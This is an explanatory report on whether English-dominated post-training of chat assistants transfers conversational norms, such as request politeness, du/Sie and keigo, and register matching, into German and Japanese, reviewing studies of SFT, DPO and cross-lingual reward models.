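# Whether English-centric post-training carries conversational norms into other major languages

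## What would it mean for conversational norms to carry over from English?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained to hold a conversation. They can do so in dozens of languages, but most of the training that shapes how they refuse, how much they apologise and how they word a request is in English. Other languages have different norms. A German speaker chooses between two words for "you" depending on who is listening, and a Japanese speaker chooses the ending of almost every sentence in much the same way. When an assistant writes German or Japanese, the habits it learned in English could help, cause problems or make no difference.

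A train passenger who is cold and wants the window closed will word the request differently to a stranger than to a friend. This is true in English, German and Japanese, but how the wording changes depends on the language. An assistant faces the same choice of wording whenever it helps a user write a message or asks the user for something.

### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. If it is given the question "What should I say to get the man opposite to close the window?", it may continue with an answer, more questions, or the rest of a short story, because all of these can follow such a sentence in a book or on a web page. Whatever it has learned about how Germans speak to strangers comes mostly from German text in such documents.

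Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers often train a separate reward model on those judgements to score new answers, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the model directly on the judged pairs, without a reward model. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers also use reinforcement learning to make answers that pass the check more likely.

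NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from June 2026, went through most of this. According to the technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained the base model on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of data that included text in English and eleven other languages, among them German and Japanese. NVIDIA then applied SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, code, safety and chat. In the final stage, more than ten specialist models guided the assistant's training on its own attempts.

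Few developers publish the language mix of their post-training data, but NVIDIA (2026) does. Its model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra lists 8.6 million English samples and 138,000 in each of nine other languages, so about 13% of the total is non-English, and German and Japanese make up about 1.4% each. For Nemotron 3 Super, released a few months earlier in March, NVIDIA (2026) counted 13.48 million English samples, 53,000 German samples and 43,200 translation pairs between English and German, so German appeared in an even smaller share of the data, less than 1%. The Japanese figures are the same.

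NVIDIA describes the non-English part of the Ultra data as reasoning and translation tasks. The separate chat data consists of about 1.3 million samples in which another model, GLM-5, answered prompts from users of the model-comparison site LM Arena, and a reward model picked the best of four answers. NVIDIA does not list German or Japanese conversation as its own category.

The closest thing to this is the safety data, which is used to train the model when and how to refuse. NVIDIA used a translation model to translate its English examples, sentence by sentence, into six languages, including German and Japanese. It then translated the results back into English and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much, about 10 to 15% per language. It trained the model on about 15,000 examples in each language. Back-translation is a sensible way to check meaning, but it can miss differences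 in formality. Because English has only one "you", German refusals using the informal and formal "you" can translate back into the same English sentence.

English dominates post-training partly because most of the available data is in English. *Multi-SFT* (2026), a collection of half a million training examples in five European languages, identifies English-centricity and licensing as the two pervasive limits of existing SFT collections. Base models also lean toward English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates, from text that open models generate, that their pretraining data contains far more English than the crawled web does.

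English-only tuning also works well enough that a developer might not look further. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on mathematics and on calling software tools. Across 220 runs, they found that training in almost any one language raised scores in all of them. Adding a second language to the English raised scores further in about three quarters of the comparisons, even when the test language was not in the training data. Although English-only post-training is still much better than none, they conclude that it is usually not the best choice.

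The English in public post-training datasets is mostly American. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted American and British word forms in 21 of these datasets. American forms were more common in every one and made up 76% of the nearly 29 million occurrences overall. Spelling and vocabulary are only indirect evidence of conversational norms, but if English norms do carry over, they are probably mostly American.

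### Asking without asking

Pragmatics is the study of how people convey and understand more than the literal meaning of their words, and how they fit their words to the situation. The cold passenger is a standard example. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand such remarks in English and Korean, and it uses nearly the same example. "It's cold in here" is a statement about the temperature, and in the right setting it is also a request to close the window.

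In 1975, the philosopher John Searle gave the classic account of indirect speech acts, in which a speaker performs one act, such as making a request, by performing another, such as asking a question or stating a fact. "Can you close the window?" is literally a question about the hearer's abilities. The hearer knows the answer is yes, assumes the speaker has some reason for asking, notices that being able to close the window is a precondition for being asked to, and so infers the request. Linguists grade requests by directness, from open commands to bare hints.

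English speakers no longer have to infer that "Can you...?" is a request, because it counts as one by convention. Such conventions are specific to each language. A word-for-word Japanese version, *mado o shimeru koto ga dekimasu ka* ("is closing the window possible for you?"), is grammatical, but a Japanese listener is likely to take it as a real question about whether the window closes or whether the listener can close it.

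Why go round the houses at all? The most influential answer comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1978, revised in 1987). Everyone, they argue, has "face", a public self-image with two sides: positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be left to do as one pleases. A request threatens the hearer's negative face. How serious the threat is depends on three things, which Brown and Levinson add up:

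W = D + P + R

Here W is the weight of the threat, D the social distance between the two people, P the hearer's power over the speaker, and R the size of the imposition as their culture ranks it. The greater W is, the more care a speaker takes. When W is lowest, the passenger just says "shut the window". As W rises, the passenger first appeals to closeness ("shut the window, mate?"), then acknowledges the hearer's freedom to refuse ("would you mind...?"), then only hints, and finally doesn't ask at all. For the window, R is small and P is near zero on most trains, so nearly all the difference between asking a stranger and asking a friend comes from D.

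### The same request in three languages

These are typical ways of asking. Other wordings would do as well, and speakers differ.

| | To a stranger | To a friend |
|---|---|---|
| English | "Excuse me, would you mind closing the window?" | "Can you shut the window?" |
| German | *Entschuldigung, könnten Sie bitte das Fenster zumachen?* (excuse-me, could you[formal] please the window shut) | *Machst du mal das Fenster zu?* (make you[familiar] just the window shut) |
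| Japanese | *Sumimasen, mado o shimete itadakemasen ka?* (excuse-me, window closing can-I-not-humbly-receive?) | *Mado shimete kureru?* (window closing give-me?) |

The English pair differs only in the amount of padding around the request. The German pair differs in padding too (the little word *mal*, roughly "just", softens the request), but also in the form of address, the pronoun or title a speaker uses for the other person. German speakers say *du* to family, friends, children and, increasingly, to colleagues and in online forums. They say *Sie* to adults they do not know and in most official business. Moving from *Sie* to *du* is a small social step that the older or more senior person usually proposes. The verb changes along with the pronoun, so a German sentence containing "you" almost always shows which relationship the speaker has assumed.

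Japanese speakers make this choice mainly through the verb, and they don't need a word for "you". The plain level (*shimeru*, "close") is for friends and family. The polite level (*shimemasu*) is the ordinary choice with people one does not know well. Honorific forms are more respectful still. They raise the other person's actions (*o-shime ni naru*) or lower the speaker's own, as in the stranger's request, where *itadaku* is a humble verb for "receive". The whole system, called keigo, marks respect for the listener separately from respect for the people spoken about. A student chatting to a friend about whether the professor has left can use an honorific verb because the subject is the professor, and still end the sentence in the plain form because the listener is a friend.

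The best-known objection to Brown and Levinson is based on keigo. In the late 1980s the linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto argued that a large part of Japanese politeness consists of recognising where two people stand and using the form that goes with it, rather than weighing up threats and choosing a strategy. Ide called this *wakimae*, usually translated "discernment". Matsumoto pointed out that speakers must choose a form even in sentences that threaten nobody's face. To mention that today is Saturday, a Japanese speaker has to end with *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, and each implies something about the listener. Kim and colleagues conclude that in Japanese and Korean requests, a direct imposition can still come across as polite if the speaker frames it in honorific or deferential forms.

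The objection has limits. The negative question in *itadakemasen ka* leaves the stranger room to refuse, just as "would you mind" does, and Ide allowed that speakers of every language use both strategy and discernment, in different proportions. But the proportions matter for an assistant. Suppose it has learned in English to add softening as W goes up. If Brown and Levinson are right about Japanese, it can do the same with Japanese words and be roughly right. If Ide and Matsumoto are right, it can add any amount of softening and still be rude. *Moshi yokattara, mado shimete kureru?* ("if it's all right with you, window closing give-me?") is gentle but wrong for an elderly stranger, because the verb is in the plain form. Calling the same stranger *du* in Germany would be a similar mistake, and adding *bitte* would not correct it.

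### Transfer of ability, import of English norms, or nothing

Cross-lingual transfer is a change in a model's behaviour in one language that comes from training in another. English post-training could change how a model converses in other languages in two different ways, or it could have no effect.

Carrying over could mean a transfer of ability, where training in English makes the model better at following the other language's own norms. The base model's training data already contains many examples of Germans making requests of strangers, but the base model doesn't reliably answer questions or fit its answers to the people they mention. English post-training could teach it to do both, while its knowledge of German would still come from the German data. Asked how to phrase a request, the tuned model would then suggest *könnten Sie bitte* for a stranger and *machst du mal* for a friend more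 reliably than before.

English norms are imported when training in English makes the model follow them while writing another language. The friend on the German train now gets *Würde es dir etwas ausmachen, das Fenster zu schließen?*, a literal rendering of "would you mind closing the window?" that is correct but oddly stiff between friends. The Japanese stranger gets the question about whether closing the window is possible. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) compare multilingual models to native English speakers who carry their habits into a second language. Their comparison concerns vocabulary and grammar, where such habits appear as translationese, the statistical traces that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the language. Conversational norms could carry over in the same way, and they may be harder to spot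 because every sentence can be fluent.

The remaining possibility is that English tuning changes little, and the model's German requests keep the mix of *du* and *Sie*, and of commands and hints, that they had after pretraining. They would not necessarily be good German requests, because if the pretraining data was mostly English, or contained a lot of text translated from English, the base model's German may already have been influenced by English norms.

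One reply can also combine two of these. A Japanese answer might get the politeness level of its verbs right, because the model better accounts for who is being addressed, and then close with a cheerful offer of further help that is more typical of American customer service.

### Comparing a model with itself

Comparing a model before and after English-only tuning separates the three possibilities. A researcher tunes a copy of the model on English data, then gives both versions the same German and Japanese prompts. Native speakers judge what share of each version's replies fits the situation by local standards, and what share follows an English pattern where a native speaker would have done something else. Many replies will count towards neither share, particularly before tuning. Under transfer of ability, the locally fitting share rises and the English-pattern share does not. Under import,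 the English-pattern share rises. If pretraining behaviour persists, neither share changes by more than chance.

E should be measured separately because F can fall for mundane reasons. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), another NVIDIA report, gives an example. NVIDIA took Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model that was already an assistant, and gave it further reinforcement learning in English only. This raised its English score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 43 to 64. NVIDIA then compared the tuned model with the original in other languages. Translation from English improved slightly, by 0.2 points for German and 0.1 for Japanese on an automatic quality score. On knowledge and reasoning questions, with reasoning switched on, scores fell by 1.6 points in German, 1.9 in Japanese and 0.6 in English. These losses are small, but scores fell in all twelve languages, both with reasoning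 on and with it off.

A drop like that is an ordinary loss of ability. It isn't evidence that English norms carried over, because a multiple-choice question about chemistry doesn't test conversational norms. The design is the right one, but NVIDIA's multilingual checks used it for translation, knowledge and reasoning, not for conversational norms. Most of the evidence that ability transfers has the same gap. Dhaliwal and colleagues also tested Japanese, but on arithmetic and tool calls, where the correct answer doesn't depend on whether the speakers are friends or strangers.

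Adding a copy tuned on other languages as well makes the comparison more informative. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) does this with Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On one measure of reasoning across five non-English languages, the English-only copy scored 5.7% below the original and the multilingual copy 31.6% above it. Both lost about 9% in correctness on English questions. This similar loss suggests that the gap between them in the other languages has to do with the language of the data rather than fine-tuning itself. An equivalent test of conversational norms would include a copy tuned on conversations that Germans or Japanese people wrote themselves.

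An experiment on requests has to use test items where the languages differ. *Könnten Sie bitte* is both what a German would say to a stranger and a literal translation of "could you please", so a model's use of it there is not evidence that the norm came from English. A request to a friend is a better test. The tuning must also visibly change the model's manner in English, or a null result in German means little. A true base model needs help to answer at all, usually a few sample exchanges in the prompt, and these can themselves set the tone. Starting from a finished assistant, as NVIDIA did, avoids that problem, but the experiment then measures only what more English training adds to the assistant's existing manner.

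Studying only finished assistants can't show whether conversational norms carried over from English. Guo and colleagues found that several open models used vocabulary less like human writing in French and Chinese than in English. They reasonably tested the post-trained versions, since those are the ones people use, but this leaves the cause open. The habits could date from pretraining, since one of the models was Llama 3.1, whose developer reported that 8% of its training data was non-English. They could also come from translated examples in post-training. A model that learned to refuse in German from translated English refusals, as Nemotron 3 Ultra partly did, may have English manners in German without any transfer between languages. The tuning data in the comparison therefore has to be only in English.

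## What conversational habits does post-training teach in English?

To test whether a habit transfers to other languages, researchers first need to show that the model learned it from English training. They can do this when a developer publishes a model after each step of its training, as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does with OLMo. Researchers can then put the same question to the base model, the version after SFT and the version after DPO. In English, the later versions are better at explaining what a speaker means, and they adapt less to a user who writes casually. Finished assistants also hedge their praise more than people do, though it is less clear that post-training causes this.

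### Reading a speaker's intention

A colleague who asks on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" might hear "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke that assumes the two people get on. Linguists call such replies alternatives, and a listener can infer something from the speaker's choice between them that neither reply states. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces AltPrag, a test built from pairs like this one. Each item has a short scenario, an opening line and two replies. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by the first reply and when someone might prefer it to the second.

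GPT-4o used scenarios from two older pragmatics tests to write the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the researchers then checked all 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. Swapping the order of the two replies doubled this to 1,300. The researchers tested 22 models: the base, SFT and DPO versions of six models that Ai2 had post-trained, and four base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Every version got the same prompt, which other researchers had designed to get coherent answers from base models.

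Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each explanation from 1 to 10 against the reference. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and DPO versions generally reached 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations in pairs. For OLMo-2-7B, the SFT version won 73% of comparisons with the base model, and the DPO version won 80% against the SFT version and 89% against the base model. But for the largest OLMo-2 model, with 32 billion parameters, the base version beat the SFT version by 57% to 43%, and the DPO version beat the SFT version in 92% of comparisons.

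Yu and colleagues report no accuracies by stage, since a free explanation has no single correct wording. They do report base models' accuracies on an older test, in which the model decides whether an indirect reply means yes or no. OLMo-2-7B got 71.7% right before any post-training. In the original 2023 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues, GPT-3, a base model 25 times its size, got 57.7%, and only models tuned on example instructions did significantly better than chance. Newer base models do so without tuning, so post-training improves an ability they already have. The amount of pretraining seems to matter a good deal. A Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48 on AltPrag, while the much larger OLMo-2-7B, trained on about 4 trillion, scored 6.13.

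For each winning explanation, GPT-4.1 also recorded what made it better. Most won by identifying the speaker's underlying goal, including two thirds of the wins for the SFT version of OLMo-2-32B. After DPO, a larger share won through what Yu and colleagues call sociopragmatic competence, which is attention to roles, relationships and what suits the occasion.

One example is an indirect request. A house painter carrying a heavy tray of paints calls to his brother, "Can you move the ladder?" The brother answers, "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now." The alternative reply is "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." All three versions of OLMo-2-7B identify the first reply as an offer of help. The base model wrongly writes that the second doesn't necessarily offer to move the ladder. The SFT version doesn't make this mistake, and adds that the first reply suits a moment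 when time is short. The DPO version also describes the impression the brother makes, as "a reliable and considerate helper".

It is hard to say how much of the gain from that last step comes from better understanding and how much from a fuller, warmer style of answer. GPT-4o wrote the references and GPT-4.1 did the judging, so explanations that sound like a finished OpenAI assistant may have an advantage. Yu and colleagues had two trained annotators rate a sample, and their choices agreed substantially with GPT-4.1's, so the gain is unlikely to reflect only one model's preferences. But a fuller answer can sway people too. All the staged models went through Ai2's post-training, so another developer's might give a different result.

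### Matching the way a user writes

People tend to shift their speech towards that of the person they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. A model doesn't necessarily do the same. For example, it may be able to explain why a colleague is joking but not joke back. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much accommodation remains after each stage of post-training.

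The study started with 287 requests for things like advice and explanations, and used rules to rewrite each one while keeping its content fixed. Each request had versions in standard American English, British English, African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and three other varieties, plus an informal and a formal version in standard English. A model then answered every version, and software counted the relevant features in its replies. The count left out quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request, to avoid counting phrases the model had copied from the user.

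The matching score compares the replies to two versions of the same request:

matching = (A − B) / (C − D)

The score is (A − B) / (C − D), where A is the feature's frequency in replies to the user's variety and B is its frequency in replies to the standard version. C and D are its frequencies in the corresponding requests. A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ. Suppose the British requests contain 5 British spellings per 100 words and the American ones contain none. If the replies to them contain 0.5 and 0.2 per 100 words, respectively, the score is (0.5 − 0.2) / (5 − 0) = 0.06. The score subtracts B because a model may use a few British spellings with everyone.

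OLMo-2-7B scored as follows.

| | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Informal register | 0.413 or 0.023, depending on the prompt | 0.039 | 0.009 |

During post-training, the model's tendency to match a user's British spelling falls by about two thirds. By the end, a user who writes "colour" gets only slightly more British spelling back than one who writes "color". The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, leaves the matching score almost unchanged at 0.060.

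The apparently larger fall in informal register, from 0.413 to 0.009, starts from an unreliable figure, because the base model was given the formatting markers that the tuned versions expect. When Kou and colleagues instead presented the request as part of a transcript between a user and "a helpful assistant", the base model scored 0.023, lower than the SFT version. A likely explanation is that the base model partly continues in the user's voice when it has no clear cue, while the transcript prompts it to write the way assistants do in its pretraining data. If so, the base model could already write in a neutral assistant voice, and post-training made that voice the default.

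The drop from SFT to DPO doesn't have this problem, because both versions got the same format. The drop is small for OLMo-2-7B, from 0.039 to 0.009, but DPO lowered the matching of informal register in all ten open models tested and of British spelling in nine.

Formal requests are the exception, as OLMo-2-7B's replies kept adapting to them at every stage, with a score of 0.141 after DPO. The model answers more formally when a user writes formally, but casual writing changes its answers little.

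The DPO version of OLMo-2-7B can still write in other ways when instructed to. When asked to reply in African American English, it used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. An instruction to match the user's style raised its British spelling score from 0.058 to 0.104. The loss of British spelling is also not inevitable. Kou and colleagues tested five commercial chatbots in October 2026, and four of them, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored about 0.2 on British spelling, slightly above the OLMo-2-7B base model. None of the five scored above 0.053 on informal register, so the finding about informal register is more dependable.

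The software found features of African American English or Singlish in fewer than 1% of the prompts in OLMo-2-7B's preference data, so dialect in the training data can hardly explain the pattern. The habit seems to be a by-product of a general preference for certain kinds of answer. This makes transfer to other languages more plausible, since a preference that spreads from ordinary English requests to unusual ones might spread further, but it is not evidence that transfer happens.

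The by-product may also favour some users. For pairs of replies that differed only in dialect features, Kou and colleagues calculated how much DPO had changed the probability of each. After they adjusted for how likely the replies had been before DPO, they found that it favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten models. However, they added this analysis after registering their plan. The planned analysis found the same preference in nine models, but it was statistically clear in only two. Social prestige may not explain the preference, because the British and Australian features were spellings, while the others were grammar and vocabulary.

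Preference tuning can also have the opposite effect. Kou and colleagues retrained a small OLMo-2 model with preference pairs that rewarded matching the user's dialect without exaggerating it, and these pairs made up a third of the data. Matching rose by 0.173, measured on dialect features that the added pairs did not contain. Using the matched replies as SFT examples instead had no effect. The same method gave a gain of only 0.017 on Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't work equally well on every model, but the OLMo-2 result suggests that preference pairs can teach a model something about register that example replies don't.

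Some kinds of matching survive tuning much better. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), an earlier study, reports that models often adapted to general features of style in conversations as much as people did, or more. Instruction-tuned models generally adapted less than base models, the same direction as Kou and colleagues' result. But when Kou and colleagues measured the replies in their own study by the use of function words (such as "the" and "of"), the scores barely changed from stage to stage. The narrowing shows up in spelling and informal wording, and a broad measure of style can miss it.

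### Hedged praise

Brown and Levinson distinguish positive politeness, which is warm, as in compliments and shows of interest, from negative politeness, which is distancing, as in hedges, apologies and indirect wording. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) examines which kind models use, with scenarios from a 2020 study by Erica Yoon and colleagues. In each scenario, someone asks the speaker for an opinion on a poem, a presentation or other work. The scenario gives the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and may also give the speaker a goal of being informative, kind, or both.

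In one study, each of 208 scenarios received three replies from people in the US or UK and one each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. A second group of 156 people chose between a human reply and a model's reply without being told which was which, and they preferred the model's in 66% of trials. The models' advantage was greatest when the speaker was supposed to be informative.

The models were nevertheless polite in a different way. As the speaker's opinion improved, people gave more compliments and hedged less, while the models gave more compliments but kept hedging. Given a poem worth two hearts out of three and the goal of being informative, one person wrote, "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good." A model said it had liked most of the poem, but "there's definitely room for improvement in a few places". That is a fair comment on a poem with that rating, but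 it becomes a problem if the reader mistakes routine caution for criticism. Zhao (2026), a master's thesis of the same title, gives the example of an assistant that calls an analysis "reasonably sound", which could hint at specific weaknesses or just be its way of approving.

The difference is statistically significant but modest, and it depends on labels that took a lot of judgement. Two language models labelled the replies first and chose exactly the same set of strategies only 40% of the time, so the researchers reviewed every label by hand. Zhao also found that the American and British participants differed in the strategies they used, so "English politeness" is an average over different habits, although only 92 of the 624 human replies were British.

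Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training models to avoid harm might have caused the hedging, but their open-ended test included no base models. Their multiple-choice test, which did include base models, required the speaker to pick one of eight phrases, such as "It was bad" or "It wasn't terrible". For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation with people's choices was 0.66 in the base model and 0.73 in the tuned one. For Qwen2.5 72B, it went from 0.65 to 0.66. So these models' choices were already fairly close to people's before post-training, at least when the test supplied the phrases. It is unknown whether the base models would also hedge their praise when writing freely.

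The data also don't support the claim that preference tuning rewards hedging because people like it. The mix of politeness strategies did not differ significantly between the replies people chose and those they rejected, so the evaluators may have liked the models' replies for other reasons.

### What there is to transfer

Post-training in English makes a model better at explaining what speakers intend than pretraining alone does, and it narrows the range of registers the model uses by default. The evidence for this narrowing is strongest at the preference-training stage. The case that post-training teaches hedged praise is weaker, because a German assistant that hedged too much might have learned to do so before any post-training.

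All of these results come from English prompts and replies, so they don't show transfer to another language, but they do suggest what to look for. If the skill at reading intentions carries over, a tuned model should get better at explaining German or Japanese hints as native speakers understand them, which would be a transfer of ability. The narrowed register is harder to classify. A neutral answer to a casual German message could be a habit from English training, or it could be the ordinary style of the written German in the pretraining data. In Japanese, an assistant that always uses polite forms might simply sound correct.

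## Does preference tuning in English change replies in other languages?

In the OLMo models, preference tuning was the training stage that narrowed register most reliably. English judgements usually dominate this stage, and they can affect German replies in two ways. A developer can tune a model only on English comparisons and let the effects carry over to German, or train a reward model on English comparisons and use it to score German replies, which then become training data. Researchers have tried both, and win rates in other languages usually rise. (A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, now usually another language model, prefers one model's answer to another's.) The replies also get longer. It is harder to say whether they suit German or Japanese listeners any better, because win rates can rise even if they don't.

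### From a judgement to a change in the model

A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which a person or another model has picked the better one. For each pair, the usual loss (the quantity that training makes small) is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here x is the prompt, a the preferred answer, b the rejected one, and r(x, a) the reward model's score for a. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between the two scores into the modeled probability that a judge prefers a to b. The logarithm is natural. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If a scores 2 points higher than b, the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. The loss depends only on this difference, so a reward model that scores every German answer 5 points too low can still rank German answers correctly.

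In an invented example, a German customer writes a formal complaint about a late parcel, and an English-trained reward model scores a reply with the formal *Sie* 1.2 and the same reply with the informal *du* 1.1. The difference of 0.1 gives *Sie* a probability of only about 0.52 of being preferred. If the model labelled a hundred such pairs at those odds, *Sie* would win about 52 and *du* about 48, so the labels would nearly cancel out. Real pairs of replies also differ in other ways. If the *du* reply includes a useful tip about tracking the parcel, worth another 0.5, it scores 1.6 and wins with a probability of 0.60. Training then pushes the model towards the reply with the informal *du*.

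Reinforcement learning can magnify a small difference in scores if that difference always favours the same option. But a model that always scores slightly higher for using the formal German *Sie* learns to use it with everybody, including friends. To teach the model when to use each pronoun, the reward has to favour *Sie* in some situations and the informal *du* in others, and no English comparison contains that choice.

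DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a loss of the same shape:

loss = −log σ(β log(p(a|x) / p₀(a|x)) − β log(p(b|x) / p₀(b|x)))

Here p(a|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer a after prompt x, and p₀(a|x) is the probability given by a frozen copy from before the tuning. β is a positive constant, and the larger it is, the less the model has to move away from the copy to satisfy a comparison. The loss falls when a has gained more probability, relative to the copy, than b has. The expression β log(p(a|x) / p₀(a|x)), which researchers call the implicit reward, replaces the score r(x, a) in the first formula. A DPO-tuned model and its frozen copy therefore amount to a reward model.

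If every preference pair is in English, the German pronouns *du* and *Sie* don't appear in the loss. Training can still change their probabilities, because the same parameters produce the model's English and its German, but the loss formula doesn't determine whether they rise or fall.

### English reward models as judges of German

The first studies had a practical motive, since human judgements are expensive and most languages have few of them. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model for each of six languages, including German, on human ratings of summaries, then used each model to improve summaries in the other five languages. They either ran reinforcement learning or sampled several summaries and kept the one with the highest score. They also tried the sampling method on chat replies in English, Spanish and Russian. The outputs were generally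 better than those of the same model after SFT alone. In the best case, human judges preferred them in more than 70% of comparisons.

Sometimes a reward model trained on another language worked better than one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up accidental preferences for particular words, which a model can exploit mostly when it writes in the reward model's language. There is only weak support for this explanation, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variance in scores when the reward model and the text shared a language and 63% when they didn't.

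The method assumes that a good English answer is still good after translation into Spanish. The paper states this assumption explicitly and describes it as generally safe, except for tasks that depend on culture. Politeness falls under that exception. The German results also come only from summaries, which give a model little occasion to choose between *du* and *Sie*.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim the same year, that English is the best language for training a reward model. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained one reward model per language on top of each of two 3-billion-parameter models. They tested the reward models on a translation of RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward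 model is right when it scores the better answer higher. On average, the English-trained models were right 3 to 4 percentage points more often than those trained in the language of the test.

Much of that lead comes from mathematics and code. On the Chinese reasoning questions, the two English-trained models scored 26.7 and 16.9 points higher than the Chinese-trained ones. On ordinary Chinese chat they scored 14.0 and 11.1 points lower, though they were 3 to 4 points ahead on harder chat questions. Without the reasoning category, they trail by two to three points on average in Chinese and lead by less than two in Korean. English training did improve ordinary chat in Spanish and Italian, by 2 to 8 points. The overall lead is therefore a poor guide to how well the models converse, particularly in languages far from English.

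Wu and Choudhury (2025) found the opposite in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. They took Reddit users' preferences between answers in three forums and translated the texts into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Reward models trained in the target language beat the English-trained one in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language and tied in the ninth. On average, they picked the preferred answer 66% of the time, against 62% for the English-trained model. The gap closed when Wu and Choudhury trained the English reward model to represent English and target-language text alike, which required text in the target language but no judgements about it. The English-trained model seems to have done worse because it processed the other languages less well, not because it lacked information about what their speakers prefer.

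The Korean test used English answers translated into Korean, along with the choices Reddit users had made between the English originals. Hong and colleagues' Korean data has the same origin. Both studies therefore measure how well a reward model predicts those choices from translated answers, and neither could detect a preference that Koreans have and Americans don't.

The current version of the method keeps the English reward model but has the model being tuned generate the answers. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and had EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model each write 64 answers per prompt. They scored the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, which is built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B but had English-only preference training. For DPO, they used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer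 about two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one.

In German, the tuned EuroLLM-9B had a win rate of 56.8% over the original according to one judge model and 54.7% according to another, after a correction for length. For Aya the figures were 62.0% and 53.3%. No change would give 50%. By contrast, SFT on translated answers in all seven languages cost the two models 3.8 and 6.9 points on German benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues argue that SFT copies a translated answer with all its flaws, while DPO only has to know which of two answers is better. (Whether answers written in the language itself would do better than translated ones is a separate question.)

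This design also limits how much English judgements can change the model's German. The model learns only from answers it already writes. If nearly all of its 64 German answers use *Sie*, both answers in a pair will usually contain *Sie*, and the model learns nothing about the pronoun from comparing them. If the answers are mixed, the result depends on the reward model's slight preference and on whatever else the *du* answers have in common. The study covers only European languages, so it offers no evidence about Japanese.

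### Tuning on English comparisons alone

When the comparisons themselves are all in English, the effect on other languages is usually positive but smaller than it could be. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, started from Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages that had gone through SFT but no preference tuning. They tuned copies of it on preference data in one, five or 23 languages. One method was DPO and the other RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a reward model scores fresh answers during training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each copy with the original on 200 prompts per language. These are the averages over all 23 languages:

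| Preference data | DPO: wins / losses | RLOO: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% / 40.6% | 46.4% / 38.9% |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8% / 39.1% | 54.4% / 35.8% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0% / 37.1% | 54.0% / 38.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2% / 39.0% | 53.4% / 37.0% |

The remaining comparisons were ties, so a win rate below 50% can still mean an improvement, and a 54.4% win rate does not mean a gain of 54.4 points. With English data alone, wins exceeded losses by 2.7 points for DPO and 7.5 for RLOO, and by about 2 and 7 points in the 22 languages other than English. Replacing four fifths of the English prompts with Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese ones raised the RLOO margin to 18.6 points. In the 18 languages that still had no preference data, it was 19.4.

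Part of that benefit probably comes from the way Dang and colleagues built the pairs. In languages other than English, one answer came from a model writing directly in the language and the other was a machine translation from English. The translation lost 91% of the time. The model could therefore learn from the five-language data to avoid text that reads like a translation, which it couldn't learn from English pairs.

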